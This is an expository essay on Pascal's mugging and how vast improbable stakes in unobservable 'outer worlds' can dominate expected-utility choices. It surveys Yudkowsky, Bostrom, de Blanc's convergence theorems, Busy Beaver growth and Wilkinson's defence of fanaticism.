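# Pascalian Dominance by Outer Worlds: When Vast, Improbable Stakes Beyond the Perceived Universe Swamp Ordinary Choices

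## Outer worlds and the agents that care about them

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know how its choices will turn out. The standard rule is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each act, and choose the act with the highest total. This rule has an odd consequence when the agent cares about what happens beyond the universe it perceives. That universe might belong to an outer world, which is a world that contains or computes the one the agent perceives and that the agent cannot observe. Perhaps somebody there is running the agent's universe as a computation. Nothing anyone has observed limits how many people an outer world could hold, so a very improbable hypothesis about one can outweigh, in the total, everything the agent knows about its own surroundings. The outermost world, which nothing else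 computes, is called base reality.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence, gave the problem its best-known form in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to run a program that simulates and kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people, a number far larger than any used in astronomy. His later essay *Pascal's Muggle* (2013) turned the threat into an offer. A man in the street claims to be a "Matrix Lord" who runs our world and many others as simulations, from a universe whose physics gives him easy access to vast computing power. He offers to save 3↑↑↑↑3 people inside his simulations for five dollars and let them live long and happy lives.

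Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money. But it bothered him that he could not say which rule of good reasoning the payer breaks. A person laughs the stranger off, but an artificial intelligence that chose strictly by calculated probabilities would have no such instinct and would act on the result of its calculation.

### Credence, utility and bits

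A credence is the probability an agent assigns to a hypothesis. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 in heads. A utility is a number for how good the agent considers an outcome. To find the expected utility of an act, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability given the act, then add the results. The philosophers Alan Hájek and Elizabeth Jackson illustrate this in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations* with a bet that pays ten dollars on heads and costs one dollar on tails. If the agent cares only about the money and values each dollar the same, taking the bet has an expected utility of (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = 4.5. Declining has an expected utility of 0, so the agent should bet.

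In the stranger's case, no coin supplies the probability. Yudkowsky's imagined agent instead gets its starting credences from a complexity prior, which halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit needed to specify it. The number of bits is the length, in binary digits (0s and 1s), of the shortest computer program that fully specifies the hypothesis. A 10-bit hypothesis starts at 1 in 1,024, an 11-bit one at 1 in 2,048, and a 20-bit one at 1 in 1,048,576. Evidence can overcome such odds more easily than one might expect. *Pascal's Muggle* points out that anyone who flips a coin twenty times and writes down the result ends up believing in a sequence that had a prior of about one in a million.

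The length of a hypothesis in English is a poor guide to its length in bits. "Thor did it" is a short explanation of lightning, but a program that simulated Thor's mind would be far longer than one that simulated the equations of electromagnetism. Similarly, a full version of the stranger's story has to include the laws of the outer world, the state of mind that led him to make the offer, and some channel between the man in the street and the operator outside. Yudkowsky allows that this could take more than 332 bits, which would put the prior below 10^-100.

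But the prior depends only on the program's length, not on its running time or memory use. An enormous outer world is therefore no less probable than a small one if their descriptions are equally short. Yudkowsky considered also penalizing hypotheses for the time and memory they require. He called this a hack that solves the problem but doubted that it was true, because an agent who reasoned that way would have grounds to think the galaxies were "tiny lights on a painted backdrop", which would take much less computation than real galaxies.

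Up-arrow notation, the computer scientist Donald Knuth's shorthand for repeated exponentiation, shows how short the description of a huge number can be. One arrow is an ordinary power, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows repeat the operation, so 3↑↑3 is 3↑(3↑3), which is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. Adding one more three to this tower of exponents gives 3↑↑4, which has over 3.6 trillion digits. Three arrows repeat the double arrow, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower 7,625,597,484,987 threes tall. Using that number as the height of a new tower, and then each result as the height of the next, gives 3↑↑↑↑3 after roughly 3↑↑↑3 rounds.

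A small program can compute this number, so writing it into the stranger's story costs few extra bits. Yudkowsky's own illustration is to take a decimal point, follow it with as many zeros as the Bible is long, and then a 1. Multiply that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 and the product is, for any purpose, still 3↑↑↑↑3. If each life counts the same, the five dollars do not register. (There are always larger numbers to put in the stranger's mouth, and with them the sum may never settle on a value at all.)

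### Why the stranger comes from outside

The Matrix matters to the story because a liar with a big number would not be enough without it. *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a retelling by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, helps show why. It is a dialogue in which the victim is Blaise Pascal and the mugger has forgotten his gun. The mugger offers to repay the ten livres in Pascal's wallet ten times over, and Pascal puts the chance of seeing the money at perhaps 1 in 1,000. When the mugger raises the offer to two thousand times, Pascal's credence drops much further, because he doubts that the man has so much money. This reasoning is sensible, and it protects Pascal as long as the mugger belongs to a world whose contents Pascal roughly knows.

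So the mugger changes his story and claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who can deliver any finite amount of utility. He offers Pascal 10^18 happy days for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. Pascal's credence that the mugger will deliver is 10^-16. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days, minus the one Pascal gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

Yudkowsky thinks Bostrom's figure is too small to make the point. He would put the chance that a random person is a Matrix Lord below 1 in 10^18, which makes the deal a bad one. He seems right about the numbers, because Bostrom's Pascal could have kept his wallet by being a few hundred times more sceptical. With 3↑↑↑↑3, no probability that a person could write out in ordinary decimals would be small enough to offset the stakes.

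A complexity prior can keep stakes that fit inside the known universe from dominating a choice, at least when the story offering them is as elaborate as the mugger's. The observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms, and *Pascal's Muggle* offers a very loose guess that a civilisation that made good use of them might get 10^80 centuries of life. If the mugger could offer all of that, and his story had a prior of 10^-100, the expected benefit would be 10^-20 of a century, which is less than a nanosecond.

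Readers of the 2007 post noticed that this defence applies only within our own universe. One commented that 3↑↑↑↑3 people would not fit in anyone's future light-cone, the region of space and time reachable from here and now. The threat would therefore have zero probability if our apparent physics were also the physics of the real world, but the commenter called that assumption "not very reasonable". In the same discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*, Nick Tarleton replied to another sceptic that if we are in a simulation, the world containing it might be able to support 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Tarleton thought that even someone who magically knew it could not might still face a figure like 10^50, though with much less force.

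Outer worlds can dominate an agent's choices even if it thinks their physics probably doesn't allow such vast stakes. Suppose it is 99.9 per cent confident that any outer world obeys laws like ours. That leaves a credence of one in a thousand for all other laws, and dividing 3↑↑↑↑3 by a thousand makes no meaningful difference. For physics to cap the stakes, the agent would have to be almost infinitely sure about the laws of a place it has never observed.

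The stakes must also matter to the agent. Someone indifferent to strangers in outer worlds can ignore the Matrix Lord, but not Bostrom's mugger, who offers Pascal more happy days of his own. Michael Vassar suggested a narrower defense, counting any number of identical lives as one, since there cannot be 3↑↑↑↑3 distinct humans. *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging* quotes Tarleton's answer, in which the stranger instead threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 units of disutility "according to your utility function", whatever those units consist of. This threat can trouble any agent for whom such a bad outcome is possible.

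### How an outer world gets into a choice

In all these stories, somebody makes a claim. Because people do what they say they will somewhat more often than chance, the claim is evidence, though very weak evidence. The people at stake don't have to live in the outer world itself. Wei Dai, commenting on *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, described a stranger who says that the real world outside also contains a second simulation, with 3↑↑↑↑3 copies of a utopian planet, and that a button here will make some of those planets slightly worse.

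But an agent can also think of the hypothesis unprompted. A commenter whom others in the 2007 thread address as Mitchell remarked that "you can pascal-mug yourself" by wondering whether your next act decides the fate of 3↑↑↑↑3 people. Hájek and Jackson make the same point with a random person in a stadium crowd, who might, for all you know, repay you for your wallet as richly as Bostrom's mugger promised. Tom McCabe thought such hypotheses were harmless because they cancel out. Typing "QWERTYUIOP" might cause untold deaths in an outer world, but it might equally prevent them, and there is no evidence either way. Yudkowsky replied that these are different hypotheses, and that an agent that actually computed their probabilities would have no reason to find them exactly equal. Any difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, would determine the agent's choices. With a messenger, one can at least say which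 way the tie breaks, which is perhaps why people remember the version with a mugger.

Some arguments for an outer world are general and have nothing to do with threats or idle fancies. Bostrom's simulation argument, in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, starts from the vast number of simulated minds that an advanced civilisation could run. According to another comment on *Pascal's Mugging*, the philosopher David Chalmers once put the odds that we are in a matrix at about 10 per cent. At odds like that, an outer world is no longer a remote possibility, but it remains improbable that a particular act of ours makes a particular, enormous difference to it.

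### Pascal's wager and ordinary high stakes

Pascalian dominance is easily confused with Pascal's own wager, which concerns an infinite reward. If God exists, those who wager for God gain infinite utility, and since any credence above zero times infinity is infinity, wagering beats every alternative with a finite expected utility. Hájek and Jackson discuss the formal problems this causes. Under the continuity axiom of standard decision theory, if you prefer salvation to a dollar and a dollar to nothing, some gamble between salvation and nothing must be worth exactly a dollar to you. If salvation has infinite value, no such gamble exists, because any chance of it above zero is worth more than a dollar. The argument also proves too much, since tossing a coin to decide whether to wager has infinite expected utility too, as does leaving the decision to a lottery with a million tickets.

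An expected utility maximiser can therefore have good reasons to reject Pascal's wager that do not apply to the mugger's offer. In Bostrom's dialogue, when Pascal says he has doubts about the mathematics of infinity, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite". A finite payoff need not violate continuity, and halving its probability halves its expected value. The objection that there are many possible gods is also weaker against the mugger. According to Yudkowsky, infinite rewards from rival gods are all the same size, so it is easy to argue that they cancel, but huge finite payoffs cancel only if their probabilities match exactly.

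Yudkowsky complains in *Pascal's Muggle* that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for the feeling of being mugged that some get from high-stakes charitable appeals, whether or not the probability is low, and says this makes him regret inventing the phrase. He had in mind charities that try to prevent human extinction. He argues that in this area we can expect to find middling chances of affecting very many people within the known universe, without relying on tiny chances. The EA Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* likens the case for such work to the case for voting in an election.

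*Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely insure against one-in-a-million risks, or act to prevent them, and nobody finds this paradoxical. One in a million is about twenty bits. The hypotheses that cause Pascalian problems are hundreds of bits less probable, and no track record or frequency bears on hypotheses that improbable.

Responses to the problem differ in which part of the agent they would alter. Accepting the conclusion changes only what the agent does, so it pays the stranger or looks for something bigger than the stranger's offer. A bounded utility function, whose values all lie between two fixed finite numbers, changes what the agent values, so that beyond some point further lives add almost nothing. A leverage penalty changes its initial beliefs by lowering a hypothesis's prior in proportion to the number of people one agent could affect if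 the hypothesis were true. Another proposal changes how much each of the 3↑↑↑↑3 people counts by giving each person a measure, a weight that is larger the more simply that person can be located among all possible worlds. The agent can also leave such cases out of its deliberation, on the grounds that their probability is too small or that they concern worlds it does not perceive.

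## How the stakes outgrow the improbability

Under a complexity prior, a story that needs a hundred more bits than its rival starts out about 10^30 times less probable. The stranger's enormous number still outweighs this penalty because, as a story gets longer, the stakes it can describe grow much faster than its improbability.

The stranger's story has two parts. The first takes c bits and describes everything except the number of lives at stake: the outer world and its laws, the operator, and the channel to the man in the street. The second is a program of k bits that prints that number. The whole story then has a prior of about 2^-(c+k). A longer program makes the story less probable but lets the stranger name a larger number. Let M(k) be the largest number that any program of at most k bits can print before it stops. The best k-bit offer is worth M(k) × 2^-(c+k) lives in expectation,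 so the stakes outgrow the improbability if M(k) grows faster than 2^(c+k).

### The largest number that k bits can name

M(k) outgrows every function that a computer can calculate. For any such function f, a program can work out f(k) and add one. The program must contain the code for f, whose length does not depend on k, and k itself, which takes only about log2 k bits (20 bits for a million) plus a few to mark where the number ends. Once k is large enough, the total is less than k bits, so the program is one of those that M(k) ranges over. It prints f(k) + 1, so M(k) is larger than f(k) for every k beyond some point. A computer can calculate 2^(c+k), and also 2^(c+k) multiplied by a trillion or by k, so M(k) eventually overtakes them all.

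M(k) is a version of the Busy Beaver function, which the mathematician Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) defines it as the longest finite running time of any Turing machine with n states started on a blank tape. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape while switching between a fixed number of internal states. The same paper notes that every general-purpose programming language has its own Busy Beaver function, so the result does not depend on a peculiar choice of machine.

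Even very small machines show this growth. With two symbols and four states, the longest finite run is 107 steps. With five states it is 47,176,870, a value first established in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025). For six states only a lower bound is known, and it is so large that writing it down takes up-arrow notation. Yet the complete rules of a six-state machine fit into 58 bits. A story can therefore include a number of that size while becoming only about 3 × 10^17 times less probable, a factor far smaller than the number itself.

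A stricter penalty on length does not help if a computer can calculate it. Even if each extra bit divided the prior by a thousand, or a k-bit hypothesis started with a prior of one over 3↑↑k, M(k) would still outgrow the penalty. The penalty could keep up only if it depended on the stakes, as a leverage penalty does, or if no computer could calculate it.

### A googol lives and a googolplex

In one of the two offers in Yudkowsky's 2013 essay, a stranger promises to save a googol (10^100) lives for five dollars. If his story takes 332 bits to describe, its prior probability is about 10^-100, and the expected benefit is about one life, which is well worth five dollars. But the story probably takes more than 332 bits, and only 40 more would reduce the expected benefit to about a trillionth of a life, which is too little to justify paying.

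In the other offer he promises a googolplex lives, which is 10^(10^100). To bring this down to one life in expectation, the story's description would have to be about 3.3 × 10^100 bits long, or more than 10^20 bits for each atom in the observable universe. The new story is far simpler than that, because it only adds one more exponentiation to the old one. If we allow a generous hundred extra bits for the change, the prior falls to about 10^-130. The expected number of lives is then 10^(10^100 − 130), where the 130 is negligible compared with 10^100.

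A large number causes this problem only if a short program can print it. A number with n random digits takes about 3.3 bits per digit to specify, so including it makes the story about 10^n times less probable, which offsets the number's size almost exactly. A short program can print a googol, but the rest of the stranger's story is long enough, and so improbable enough, to offset it. Yudkowsky concluded that it takes at least two exponentiations to exceed the penalty for length, because that penalty is itself a single exponential.

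### Why the total never settles

The agent's problem is worse than a bad bargain, because it can think of offers larger than a googolplex. Yudkowsky described an agent whose every decision depends on remote chances of affecting 3↑↑4 people, until still more remote chances of affecting 3↑↑5 people take over, and so on without end. The agent's expected utility is supposed to be the sum of the terms these chances contribute, but the terms keep growing, so the sum has no definite value. An infinite sum has a definite value only if its running total approaches some number, which requires the terms to shrink towards zero.

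Prediction does not have this problem. When the agent uses the same hypotheses to forecast tomorrow's weather, no hypothesis can give rain a probability above 1. None can therefore add more to the forecast than its own credence, so the long hypotheses soon stop mattering. Utility has no such limit unless the agent's utility function is bounded.

The St Petersburg game is a classic case of the same failure. A coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2 if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible length of game adds 1 to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and so on), so the total is infinite although every prize is finite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) points out that a one-half chance of playing has the same infinite expectation as playing for certain, and so does a game with every prize doubled. An agent that goes by expected value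 therefore has no reason to prefer the doubled game.

Including losses makes the problem worse, because expected utility can then be undefined. For example, the series 1 − 2 + 4 − 8 + 16 − … has running totals of 1, −1, 3, −5, 11 and so on, which do not approach any number or infinity. An agent that can do enormous harm as well as enormous good faces a sum like this for every act, so it cannot rank its acts by expected utility.

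An actual computer would consider only finitely many hypotheses, so it would always reach a total. But that total would mostly reflect the largest stakes it had considered before it stopped, and one more hypothesis might reverse its ranking of the acts. More computing time would not make the answer more accurate, because there is no correct value for it to approach.

*Evaluating the Infinite* describes how some decision theorists keep unbounded utilities anyway and look for other ways to order such gambles. Its own method adds up the outcomes' contributions in order of utility and allows infinite numbers as totals, so a 50% chance of playing the St Petersburg game is worth half as much as playing it for certain. This would let an agent rank some of the acts that ordinary expected utility leaves unranked. However, it seems unlikely to stop outer worlds from dominating the agent's choices,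 because when two running totals keep growing, their ranking depends on how they compare at the largest stakes.

### De Blanc's two theorems

In the summer of 2006, Yudkowsky discussed a variant of the mugging with several people, including Peter de Blanc, a mathematician at Temple University. De Blanc proved in two short papers that the failure of expected utility to converge is general.

*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc 2007) uses the simpler setting. The environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent chooses an input and cares about the output. It has already tried finitely many inputs, and it gives some probability to every computable function that fits the results. These probabilities need not be computable, but each must lie above a positive floor that a computer can calculate from the function's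 program. For example, a prior could give the i-th program on a list a weight of 2^-i. The absolute value of the agent's utility function must never be less than that of some unbounded computable function. De Blanc proves that for any untried input, the sum of probability times utility does not converge.

The proof uses the growth argument to build hypotheses. It lists all programs in order and defines B(j) as the largest number that any of the first j programs prints when given the input in question. B is another Busy Beaver function, so it exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. The proof then builds a hypothesis from the program that prints B(j). This hypothesis reproduces every result the agent has already seen, and for any other input it returns a number whose utility has an absolute value of at least B(j). A computer can find such a number by searching, because the utility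 function is verifiably unbounded.

The wrapper adds little complexity to the program inside it, so the new hypothesis has a probability of at least 1/q(j), where q is some computable function. But B(j) is at least as large as q(j) for infinitely many j, and for each of these, the hypothesis's probability multiplied by the size of its utility is at least 1. A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge. Since bounded utilities always give a convergent sum, de Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has convergent expected utilities if and only if it is bounded.

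*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) considers an agent that alternates between acting and perceiving forever, which is closer to an agent in a world than one that acts once on a row of numbers. The agent evaluates policies, which are rules for choosing each action based on everything that has happened so far. Its prior again gives every computable environment a probability above a computable lower bound, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its perceptions. De Blanc requires the utility function to be "computably unbounded from above". Roughly, this means that a program can inspect the beginning of a sequence and certify a lower bound on the utility of the whole, and that these bounds can be arbitrarily large. The expected utility of every policy is then either infinite or undefined. If the function is also computably unbounded from below,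 the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

The environments in this second proof repeat everything the agent has perceived so far, then show it something of enormous utility. Because they fit the evidence perfectly, Bayes' rule never lowers their probability, so the agent still faces the problem however long it observes before choosing.

These environments also show the agent the enormous reward whatever it does next, so their terms cancel if the agent subtracts one policy's sum from another's. De Blanc's papers do not discuss this difference, but much the same steps show that it still contains enormous terms. The agent's hypotheses include environments that show it the enormous reward only if it takes a particular next action. Such an environment takes only slightly more code, and it contributes an enormous term to the difference between a policy that takes that action and one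 that does not.

The 2009 theorem assumes that the agent values only its own perceptions, which is its most important limit for outer worlds. De Blanc thinks this may be his most questionable assumption. He likens it to supposing that a person cares about perceiving family and friends but not about the family and friends themselves. The theorem does not apply to someone who wants the stranger's simulated people to live, because that person cares about lives that nobody here will ever perceive. De Blanc says that convergence would then depend on the utility function, and that his argument might extend to some larger class of utility functions.

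De Blanc's proof probably extends to the altruist in Pascal's mugging. Suppose the agent assigns a utility to the world each hypothesis describes, counting every happy life in it equally. It can then consider hypotheses on which everything it has seen is real and M(k) happy people live somewhere out of sight. The construction guarantees the utilities of these hypotheses, which grow as fast as the rewards in the proof.

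De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the result. One is for the utility function to be unbounded but uncomputable. For example, an agent might value each sequence of perceptions by its complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. If the i-th program on the list has a weight of 2^-i, this agent's expected utility is finite, because the program's place on the list specifies it in about log2 i bits, and the utility of its output can't be much more than log2 i. Unboundedness alone is therefore not enough for the result, although few people value anything in this way. The agent might also leave some computable environments out of its hypotheses, but then it could never discover that it lived in one of them. De Blanc suggests that bounding the utility function may be the simplest remedy.

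A later paper, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), studies the same kind of agent under a condition that prevents this problem. It requires the utility function of AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs all computable environments, to be continuous so that a best policy exists. Continuity means, roughly, that a long enough stretch of history determines the utility of the whole history to any desired precision. When the actions and perceptions come from a finite set, every continuous utility function is bounded, so the condition excludes the functions that de Blanc's theorem covers. The paper also gives an example of what can happen without continuity. An agent must take a certain action at some point, but it always does better to wait one more step, so no policy is best even though every policy has a well-defined value.

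### Whether opposite hypotheses cancel

The enormous terms might be harmless if they cancelled in pairs, as Tom McCabe argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Mugging*. His example was typing "QWERTYUIOP". The hypothesis that this kills 3↑↑↑↑3 people and the hypothesis that it saves as many differ by about one word. Nothing favors one over the other, so the expected effect of typing it would be zero.

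Other readers extended the argument to the stranger himself. He might kill the people even if he gets his five dollars, or spare them even if he does not. What we know about how often people keep their word may not apply to a being from outside the Matrix. If he is an ordinary man, he has told an outrageous lie for money, which is a reason to doubt the rest of what he says. One commenter, Andrew, complained that Yudkowsky was making up all the numbers while insisting that the total come out in favour of paying.

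Yudkowsky replied that nearly equal probabilities are not enough. Suppose the two mirror-image hypotheses about the keyboard each have a probability of around 10^-100, and a googolplex lives are at stake. For the two terms to cancel to within one life, the probabilities would have to agree to about a googol decimal places. With 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even that much agreement would be far too little.

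A complexity prior will not make the deadly keyboard and the life-saving one equally probable. If the program for the deadly keyboard is one bit shorter, that keyboard starts out twice as probable. Even if the shortest programs are the same length, longer programs that do the same things also add to the probabilities, and their contributions need not be equal. Which keyboard is more probable may depend on the programming language in which the agent measures length. The choice of language would then determine whether the agent types, even though it is unrelated to whether typing is dangerous.

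A designer could require the agent to give mirror-image hypotheses equal priors, but the balance would last only until some evidence arrived, and almost anything counts as evidence here. Even the stranger's statement is weak evidence. If his conduct suggests that paying him makes the deaths more likely, Yudkowsky answers, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem." The agent will then keep its five dollars, but for the sake of 3↑↑↑↑3 people, and it would let the Earth burn rather than hand the money over. One commenter on *Pascal’s Mugging* thought that even the keyboard example was not free of evidence, since the operator of the simulation might have planted the idea of that particular string in McCabe's mind. This is very far-fetched, but any imbalance, however implausible, is enough to decide the matter.

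The symmetry argument works better for people than for the machine Yudkowsky had in mind. A person who can't work out which keyboard hypothesis is more probable may reasonably treat them as equally probable and keep typing. An agent that can calculate the two probabilities can't use ignorance as a reason to treat them as equal.

Even perfect symmetry would not give the agent an expected utility. Suppose the stakes a, b, c, … are increasingly large products of probability and utility, and each has an exact opposite. The series a − a + b − b + c − c + … has running totals of a, 0, b, 0, c, 0, …. If the agent adds the terms in pairs, the total is zero, but if it groups them as a + (b − a) + (c − b) + …, the total grows without limit. The agent would need something besides the probabilities and utilities to decide which grouping to use.

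The cancellation reply was most attractive where nobody was making threats, so its failure means the problem arises even without a mugger. Giving the five dollars to a malaria charity might also please or anger someone in an outer world. The mugger draws attention to one such possibility, and there is little reason to think it is the largest. An agent that did the whole calculation might ignore him and act on a stranger possibility instead. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that he had failed to make this clear in his original post.

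### Bostrom's smaller numbers

Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, also called *Pascal's Mugging*, lacks this generality because Pascal states his credence before he hears the final offer. He gives a probability of 10^-16 that the mugger will deliver whatever he promises that night, however extravagant. The mugger then sets the reward at a hundred times what would make the deal exactly fair.

Pascal's assumptions make him easy for the mugger to exploit. His utility function is unbounded, and it values two thousand happy days exactly twice as much as a thousand. He rejects risk aversion and does not discount the future. Worst of all, he commits to a single probability for every promise the mugger might make, so the mugger doesn't need to show that the stakes grow faster than the probability shrinks. Whatever probability p Pascal names, the mugger can promise more than 1/p happy days.

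*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* discusses an objection by Peter Baumann, who replied to Bostrom in the same issue of *Analysis*. Baumann found it extremely implausible that Pascal's credence should not depend on the size of the promise. This independence is certainly odd, because Pascal had grown more doubtful when the mugger raised his earlier offer of money. If Pascal's credence had kept falling at least as fast as the promised reward rose, no increase would have improved the deal.

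*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* goes further and argues that Pascal could not have had a probability for "any promise". The mugger could offer any of infinitely many whole numbers, and if each offer has some chance of being honoured, the chances must supposedly add up to 1 or to infinity, both of which are ridiculous. This argument is mistaken, and Baumann's simpler complaint is better, because infinitely many positive numbers can have a small sum. For example, ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 and so on add up to ½. A complexity prior relies on this to spread its probability over infinitely many hypotheses.

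A complexity prior would also have protected Pascal without any rule about promises. The mugger offers 10^18 happy days, or about 2^60. If his story about the Seventh Dimension takes more than 60 bits to specify, its prior is so low that the expected gain is less than the one happy day Pascal would give up. At 100 bits, the expected gain is less than a millionth of a second of happiness. Yudkowsky's stranger succeeds even if his victim hears the number before choosing a probability and lowers that probability for every bit in the story, because 3↑↑↑↑3 is large enough to outweigh the reduction.

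## The case for following the larger stakes

Anyone who finds the stranger's offer absurd can blame the expected utility rule, and perhaps a sensible agent would stop following it long before the probability fell to 10^-100. But the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In defence of fanaticism* (2020) that much weaker principles lead to the same conclusion even without the rule.

Wilkinson defends fanaticism. On this view, for any sure good, however large, and any probability above zero, however small, some finite payoff is big enough that a chance of it at that probability, with nothing otherwise, is better than the sure good. Unlike the expected utility rule, fanaticism does not fix how big the payoff must be. A fanatic could require far more than double the payoff when the probability is halved.

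### Dyson's Wager

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two charities to which you could give $2,000. One hands out bednets against malaria and would certainly prevent one death with your money. The other studies how to compute with positronium, as the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested. This form of matter will be everywhere in the far future of our universe. If the universe has the right structure, which it probably does not, people could one day use positronium to run minds living blissful lives without end. There is a tiny chance that the research will succeed only because of your donation and that infinitely many blissful lives will follow.

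Expected value favours the research even if that chance is 1 in 10^100. It would still do so if the bednets saved a billion people instead of one, or if the number of blissful lives were finite but large enough. Wilkinson assumes that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value of the lives it contains, so each further happy life adds as much as the one before. The argument depends little on this assumption, since one can build similar examples for most other accounts of value, including one based on the average value of lives.

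Wilkinson admits that the verdict is very hard to believe, but replies that intuition is a poor guide to small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. People who wrongly treat 1 per cent as zero may also be wrong to treat 10^-100 as zero. This weakens the objection but doesn't give a reason to fund the research. The arguments for funding it also rely on intuitions, many of them about enormous numbers of lives, and those may be no more trustworthy.

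### Twenty-three thousand good trades

The simplest positive argument uses a long chain of trades. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), you are on your deathbed, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems worth making because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of a per cent. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and you die that night.

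A similar chain of trades leads from one certain rescue to the stranger's odds. Suppose each trade multiplies the number of lives saved by 10 and the probability of saving them by 0.99. Each trade then lowers the base-10 logarithm of the probability by about 0.004365, so reaching 10^-100 takes 100 ÷ 0.004365, or about 22,900, trades.

| Trades | Lives saved | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
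| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 80 | 10^80 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.00004 |
| 22,911 | 10^22,911 | 10^-100 |

If each gamble is better than the one before, and betterness is transitive, then the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. The stranger promises 3↑↑↑↑3 lives, which is far more than 10^22,911, so his offer would be better still at the same odds. Someone who gives his story a probability of 10^-1,000 needs only ten times as many trades. The gambles in between only connect the two ends of a ranking, so nobody has to offer them, and it does not matter that the lives outnumber the atoms in the observable universe after about 80 trades.

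Wilkinson calls the premise behind each step Minimal Tradeoffs. Under this premise, for some fixed ratio below one, such as 0.99, a large enough increase in a payoff can always make up for multiplying its probability by that ratio. The increase can be far more than tenfold, and it can differ from step to step. Because the ratio is fixed, enough trades will bring the probability below any positive number.

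Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of the value of gambles must respond to the chain in at least one of three ways. It can accept fanaticism, which they call recklessness. It can be timid, which means that, however strictly one defines "slight", some slight drop in the probability of some payoff outweighs every finite increase in its size. Or it can deny transitivity, so that every trade is an improvement even though the last ticket is no better than the first.

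Beckstead and Thomas mostly leave the denial of transitivity to others, though they think it reasonable to become more confident in it after seeing how the alternatives fare. Denying transitivity is awkward for an agent that has to act. If the agent prefers the first ticket to the last, it will pay a little to swap back, and the devil can then lead it through the same series of trades again.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that timidity requires more than caution about risking something precious. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory might imply that a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives would be no better. Now suppose the raffle is changed to save 10,000 lives with probability 9.9 per cent and 999 lives with the remaining 0.1 per cent. This seems a clear improvement, since the worst it can do is lose one life in a very unlikely case. A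 second change of the same kind raises the larger number to 100,000 and lowers the smaller to 998. After a thousand such changes, the raffle saves 10^1,003 lives with probability 9.9 per cent and nobody in the unlikely case. On the timid theory, this is no better than the original raffle, so at least one of the changes was not an improvement. For that change, the theory implies that a 0.1 per cent chance of losing one life outweighs a tenfold increase in the lives saved with a probability 99 times as high.

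Wilkinson does not think the chain settles the matter, and allows that denying Minimal Tradeoffs may seem less strange than accepting fanaticism. A further argument therefore concerns what the denial implies. Suppose someone holds that no number of lives at probability 10^-100 is better than a thousand lives for certain. If N lives at those odds would be better than one life for certain, then multiplying both numbers of lives by a thousand ought not to change the ranking, so 1,000 × N lives at 10^-100 should be better than a thousand for certain, which the person denies.

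The person might answer instead that no number of lives at a probability of 10^-100 is better than a sure good, however small. Then there must be two probabilities between 10^-100 and 1, as close together as one likes, such that no payoff at the lower one is better than even a trivial payoff at the higher one. Wilkinson finds such sensitivity to small differences in probability absurd. The demand that rankings survive multiplication is less secure, because anyone who thinks that extra lives should count for less and less in a gamble has already rejected it. The argument gives such a person little new reason to accept its conclusion.

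### Uncertainty about everything else

Wilkinson's remaining arguments concern lives that the agent cannot affect. One is a version of the Egyptology objection, that the right choice today should not depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. The other, which Wilkinson calls the Indology objection, relies on stochastic dominance, the principle that one gamble is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some. Even many critics of expected utility accept this principle.

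Suppose an agent who rejects fanaticism can either save one life for certain or take a 10^-100 chance of saving a vast number, and does not prefer the gamble. The agent is also unsure how much good there is in the rest of the world. For any target total of good, saving the one life makes the difference between missing and reaching it only if everything else falls short by one life or less. The gamble, if it succeeds, makes up almost any shortfall. If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the chance of falling short by one life or less is less than 10^-100 times the chance of falling short at all. Whatever the target, the gamble then gives a better chance of reaching it, so stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the gamble.

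Wilkinson supposes that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, whose history is still poorly known, and that years of research could resolve it. Once the agent knew the total, it would be adding the same known amount to both options, which should not change their ranking, so it would go back to not preferring the gamble. An agent that rejects fanaticism therefore prefers the gamble today while knowing that it would stop preferring it if it learned the facts, whatever they were. A fanatic avoids this reversal by preferring a large enough gamble both before and after the research.

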